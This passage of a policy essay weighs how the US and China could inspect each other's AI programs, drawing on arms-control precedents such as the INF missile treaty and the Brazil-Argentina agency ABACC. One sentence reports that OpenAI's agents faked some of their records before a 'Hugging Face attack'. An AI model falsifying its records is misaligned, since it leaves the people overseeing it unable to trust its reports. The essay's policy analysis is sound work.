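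The accounting networks come closest to working inside both US and Chinese AI developers. EY firms have long audited Alphabet, which owns Google, and Baidu, a leading Chinese AI developer. These audits cover only the companies' accounts, and different national firms carry them out, but they show that competitors in both countries will trust the same network with their financial secrets when the law or investors require it.

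METR or Apollo could first pair with Concordia to observe one dangerous-capability test in each country, with the same right to publish in both. This is the same small first step suggested for UN experts.

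## Mutual inspection and joint agencies

Washington and Beijing could also do without an intermediary and send their own officials to inspect each other's AI programs. A government trusts its own inspectors more than anyone else's, and they have the strongest reason to look hard. The two sides would not have to agree on a neutral country or an auditor. If one side obstructed a visit, the other could obstruct the next one, which would be faster than waiting for an intermediary's board to vote on a penalty. According to an article in Lawfare, privacy-preserving computation would let each side verify the other's compliance directly without either revealing secrets. Until such tools are ready, though, each side would have to admit employees of the rival government as inspectors.

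### Who inspects whom in arms control

When only two countries sign a treaty, they nearly always inspect each other. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements, which includes 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analyse the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 31 agreements. Their figures imply these totals:

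| Type of treaty | Parties' own inspectors | Institutional inspectors | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |

American and Chinese negotiators who insisted on using their own inspectors would therefore be following almost every bilateral precedent. But these counts don't measure whether the inspectors caught anyone cheating. Nor are the 99 mechanisms independent choices, because one treaty between Washington and Moscow can contribute several that reflect a single decision. The database has no US-Chinese example, because the two countries have never signed a bilateral arms control treaty with inspections.

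Andersson Sundén and colleagues think multilateral treaties often use institutional inspectors partly because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable as more countries join. Two countries need one arrangement, whereas 193 would need 18,528, one for each pair. If that is the main reason, the US and China could do without an institution until other countries joined their agreement.

Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge checks in the data, which Chennery and colleagues take as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when one country accuses another. That is a small sample, though, and a treaty can provide for challenge inspections that nobody ever requests. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight and build an international inspectorate for the long term, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient for a technology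 that is spreading worldwide.

### Living beside the rival's missile factory

Mutual inspection has been most effective under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it that December, it took effect the following June, and inspectors were at work by July. Negotiations had begun in 1981, but once the two leaders wanted an agreement, they didn't have to wait for a new agency.

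The hardest site to check was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside but were not interchangeable. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, which had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

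The Americans at Votkinsk worked outside the factory, where they watched the exits, measured any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and X-rayed the canisters that carried SS-25s. They could also have up to eight canisters a year opened. These checks were enough to show that no SS-20 was leaving, and revealed little about how the SS-25 worked.

In March 1990, Soviet officials objected to the X-ray machine and sent missiles out before the Americans could scan them. The United States protested, and the two governments negotiated rules for operating the machine. They didn't need an outside judge, partly because each had inspectors at the other's factory and could retaliate.

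Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could count chips in and out in much the same way, but they would not see someone send a trained model out over a network cable. Staffing would also be a problem, because posting 30 resident inspectors at each of 50 Chinese data centres would take 1,500 Americans, about five times as many inspectors as the IAEA employs worldwide. Mutual inspection of that many sites would need sealed monitors at most of them and resident inspectors at only a few.

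### The Whole-Lab Inspection proposal

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes going far beyond the gate. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published the idea in August, a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to support international work on pacing automated AI development. They say human inspectors could do the monitoring now, in reply to sceptics who think a slowdown has to wait for technology that can resist a hostile state.

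Under Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code repositories and records of what the chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to that of a company's chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything.

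Inspectors looking for cheating would start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check what each was for. AI agents would search the rest of the records and pass suspicious items to a person. Choussat and Khoja say much of the evidence already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. To hide a large run, a developer would have to falsify the job logs, the chip records and many people's messages so that they all matched.

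This would be strong evidence that declared sites were obeying the training limit. Choussat and Khoja also want inspectors to enforce limits on AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves, and on the later stages of training that give a finished model new skills. Those rules are harder to check because important experiments can be very small. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. An inspector who began with the largest jobs would reach an eight-chip experiment last, if at all, and the developer could run it outside the declared sites.

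Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. Inspectors would be unwise to rely on the company's agents, because OpenAI's agents faked some of their records before the Hugging Face attack.

### Would inspectors learn anything spies don't already know?

Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan would make AI companies transparent to a rival, but they argue that this would not change much because the companies already leak. Staff move between developers, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide message boards. A government can bribe or coerce an employee, hack the network or tamper with equipment before delivery. Choussat and Khoja think a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to the other anyway.

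A ban on inspectors would not keep secrets safe, but the argument that inspection therefore adds little risk works fully only if theft is almost certain. If Chinese intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of stealing a particular training method this year, and an inspector were sure to see it, inspection would double the expected loss. Stolen information also tends to be partial and out of date, while an inspector with access to the code and the staff's messages could find out which version worked and why.

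The United States would lose more than China, because American developers lead and keep most of their best models closed. The proposal would also give Chinese officials more access than Anthropic gives METR's six embedded evaluators, who usually can't see how Anthropic's models are designed.

Choussat and Khoja say that if one country refused or expelled inspectors, the other could still slow that country's AI work with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. That fallback weakens their answer on espionage, because an inspector who had read the code and logs would know where to attack, and the host government would be aware of this from the start.

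American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades and learned little about how to build them. Inspectors at an AI company could learn more, because the records that prove compliance often also show how to train the model.

Inspectors could have narrower access if, as Scher describes, AI tools screened a developer's code and reported only whether it appeared to break the rules. Officials from a researcher's own country could sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct, though they could also frighten an honest witness. Scher's precedent for permanent auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government.

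### When American and Chinese weapons scientists worked together

The United States and China have shared secret technical work before. After the CIA lost its listening posts for Soviet missile tests in the 1979 Iranian revolution, it helped set up replacements in Xinjiang, in western China, with American equipment and Chinese operators. The arrangement worked because both governments were monitoring a third country, the Soviet Union.

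The exchanges between US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s are a better guide, because the two countries were opening up to each other. Danny Stillman, who had run the intelligence division at Los Alamos, began touring Chinese weapons sites in 1990. By the middle of the decade, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia had started exchanges with Chinese nuclear institutes. These covered subjects such as guarding nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying a nuclear test ban, and avoided weapon design. In July 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing.

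The programme was over within a year. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of giving China warhead secrets. In May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington. Relations were already at their worst in years when, later that month, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons, which Beijing denied.

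Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised for the way the government had treated him. No public evidence shows that the exchanges themselves gave away a weapon design. They ended anyway, although they were far less intrusive than Whole-Lab Inspection would be. An AI inspection agreement should therefore specify what happens to visits during a spying investigation, because the first arrest could otherwise end them all.

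Some of the history is encouraging. The two countries resumed work on nuclear security in the following decade and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016. Under a 2004 understanding, US Commerce Department officials also visit Chinese companies, with Chinese officials involved, to check how they use American exports. Checking licensed H200s during those visits would be a much smaller step than admitting inspectors to a laboratory.

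Scientists on both sides are still interested in the subject. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Sandia paper by Camp and Bachman (2025), recommends that American national laboratories help run unofficial AI talks with China. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes work by the same Beijing institute on checking warheads without revealing their design. The Chinese researchers complain that devices showing only "yes" or "no" are so complex that each side must trust that the other hasn't hidden a back door in them. A jointly checked data centre would have the same problem.

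Current US-China politics would not support much cooperation of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September 2026 summit (an incident channel and a dialogue) may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### How Brazil and Argentina check each other

Brazil and Argentina created an arrangement that falls between mutual inspection and a neutral agency. In the 1970s and early 1980s, both had military governments and secret programmes to enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After civilians returned to power, their presidents toured each other's sensitive plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control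 of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC.

ABACC has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. A commission with two members from Argentina and two from Brazil oversees a small secretariat. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. Most of them work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join ABACC only for missions. Each inspector therefore has a rival's motive but reports to a joint office, under rules that both countries wrote.

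The IAEA also inspects Brazil and Argentina. Under a four-way agreement that took effect in 1994, it coordinates inspections with ABACC and takes ABACC's results into account, but it must be able to reach its own conclusion. This independence matters to other countries, which might worry that two friendly neighbours would overlook each other's violations. It also gives Brazil and Argentina a second opinion if their inspectors disagree.

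The arrangement has worked even when a country wanted to keep industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the agency accepted a compromise that kept parts of the machines covered and let inspectors follow the uranium through the plant.

ABACC's success may owe more to politics than to its design. Brazil and Argentina had already decided to stop competing, and neither had a weapon to give up or a commanding lead to protect. The United States and China have made no such decision about AI. The order of events in South America is still a useful precedent, because the presidential visits came years before the inspectors. An American and a Chinese official could similarly tour one data centre in each country without any agreement on what to certify.

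### Looking for undeclared data centres from outside

Neither Whole-Lab Inspection nor an agency like ABACC would find an undeclared site. To find one, each government would have to use its own satellites, intercepts and informants. This suits mutual inspection, because a government can act on intelligence without showing it to anyone.

Treaties can make such surveillance easier. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that protect it from interference and all seven that forbid concealment are in bilateral treaties. The 1987 treaty also let the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the shelter roofs at a mobile-missile base so that satellites could see inside. An AI agreement could forbid disguising cooling equipment or require advance notice of large underground construction.

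Chip records give a rough limit on what could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Chip records would not rule out a forbidden run, because a million H100s assembled in one place could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three days at 40 per cent of full speed.

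Satellite images are better at revealing large data centres than small ones. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below it. At around 10,000 chips, the cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Scher and Thiergart add that infrared images may show whether a data centre is running, but visual images are unlikely to show whether it is doing AI work.

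*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a government might be able to hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could break the example limit in a month.

Informants may be the best hope of finding a secret data centre. Scher suggests a reward scheme modelled on the American one for securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer at a secret Chinese data centre would need more than money, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to the engineer's family. Beijing would probably see that as recruiting spies, so an agreement would have to explicitly allow it.

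### A joint team for AI

An AI agency could combine ABACC's mutual inspections with a little outside help. Suppose Washington and Beijing set up a joint office, paid half its costs each and chose a chair from a third country, whom neither could dismiss alone. An inspection might then work as follows:

1. Both governments give the office a list of their large data centres, and the chair picks the sites to visit by lot.
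2. Two American and two Chinese inspectors go to each site. In China, the Americans choose which machines and records to examine, while the Chinese watch them and protect unrelated secrets. In the United States they swap roles.
3. The team works on computers that stay at the site. All four sign an account of the facts, or write down where they disagree.
4. If they disagree about a training record, the developer sends it, encrypted, to a neutral laboratory, which re-runs it in the same way as a jointly checked data centre would.
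5. The chair publishes the team's account, any disagreement and the laboratory's answer. The two governments decide whether the facts amount to a violation.

The chair would not vote, because both governments would direct all their pressure at any neutral party who held the deciding vote. The chair's only job would be to keep the process going, since either side can stall a two-sided body.

Pairing the inspectors has limits. An American could not easily copy a file with two Chinese colleagues watching, but could still memorise a good idea. The Chinese pair would be very unlikely to sign a finding against their own government, and two Americans might feel similar pressure at home. Honest and dishonest disagreements would look the same on paper, so the laboratory would have to tell them apart.

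The laboratory could re-run disputed training records with modest equipment. If the teams examined 2,000 training records a year and disagreed about 2 per cent, the laboratory would receive 40. At 100 chip-days each, re-running them would take 4,000 chip-days, or eight days on 500 H200s. Some disputes would be about what a record meant, and re-running it would not settle those.

To find undeclared sites, each government would use its own satellites and agents. It could then demand a limited number of short-notice visits, naming the site to the chair without having to reveal how it found it. The limit would discourage using visits to spy. But a hidden site would most likely be on a military base, and neither government is likely to open one at the other's request.

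### Jobs the two governments can't do for each other

The two governments could check the training limit at declared sites without a third party, except where records are disputed. They could also search for undeclared sites on their own, at least inside each other's borders. But American and Chinese inspectors could enter data centres in Malaysia or Brazil only with the host government's permission. The host would have to inspect them itself or invite somebody else to do it.

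Danger tests are much less suitable for mutual inspection. A Chinese official watching an American model break into a simulated power company would learn how the attack worked, and so would an American watching a Chinese model. Each government would also have reasons to judge the rival's model harshly and its own leniently when deciding whether a model passed. Evaluators from outside both countries could run the tests and tell the two governments only the agreed result. Dong, who favours verification, warns that even the record of arms control inspections offers only limited guidance for AI.

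A third party can also help other countries judge who is telling the truth. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty, and Russia denied it. The treaty's factory inspections had ended in 2001, as scheduled, and no neutral body was responsible for investigating. America's NATO allies did not formally declare Russia in breach until December 2018. Governments in Europe, India or Africa would have the same trouble judging an American accusation about a Chinese training run, especially if the evidence came from satellite images that the United States would not show them.

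Finally, two governments can agree to keep a problem secret. The United States raised the cruise missile with Russia privately in 2013, a year before it told the public. A private complaint can be the best way to end a violation, but the United States and China might also keep quiet about each other's dangerous models because each had one of its own. Only a chair or an outside certifier with the right to publish could prevent that, so both governments would be more tempted to leave out that right than any other.
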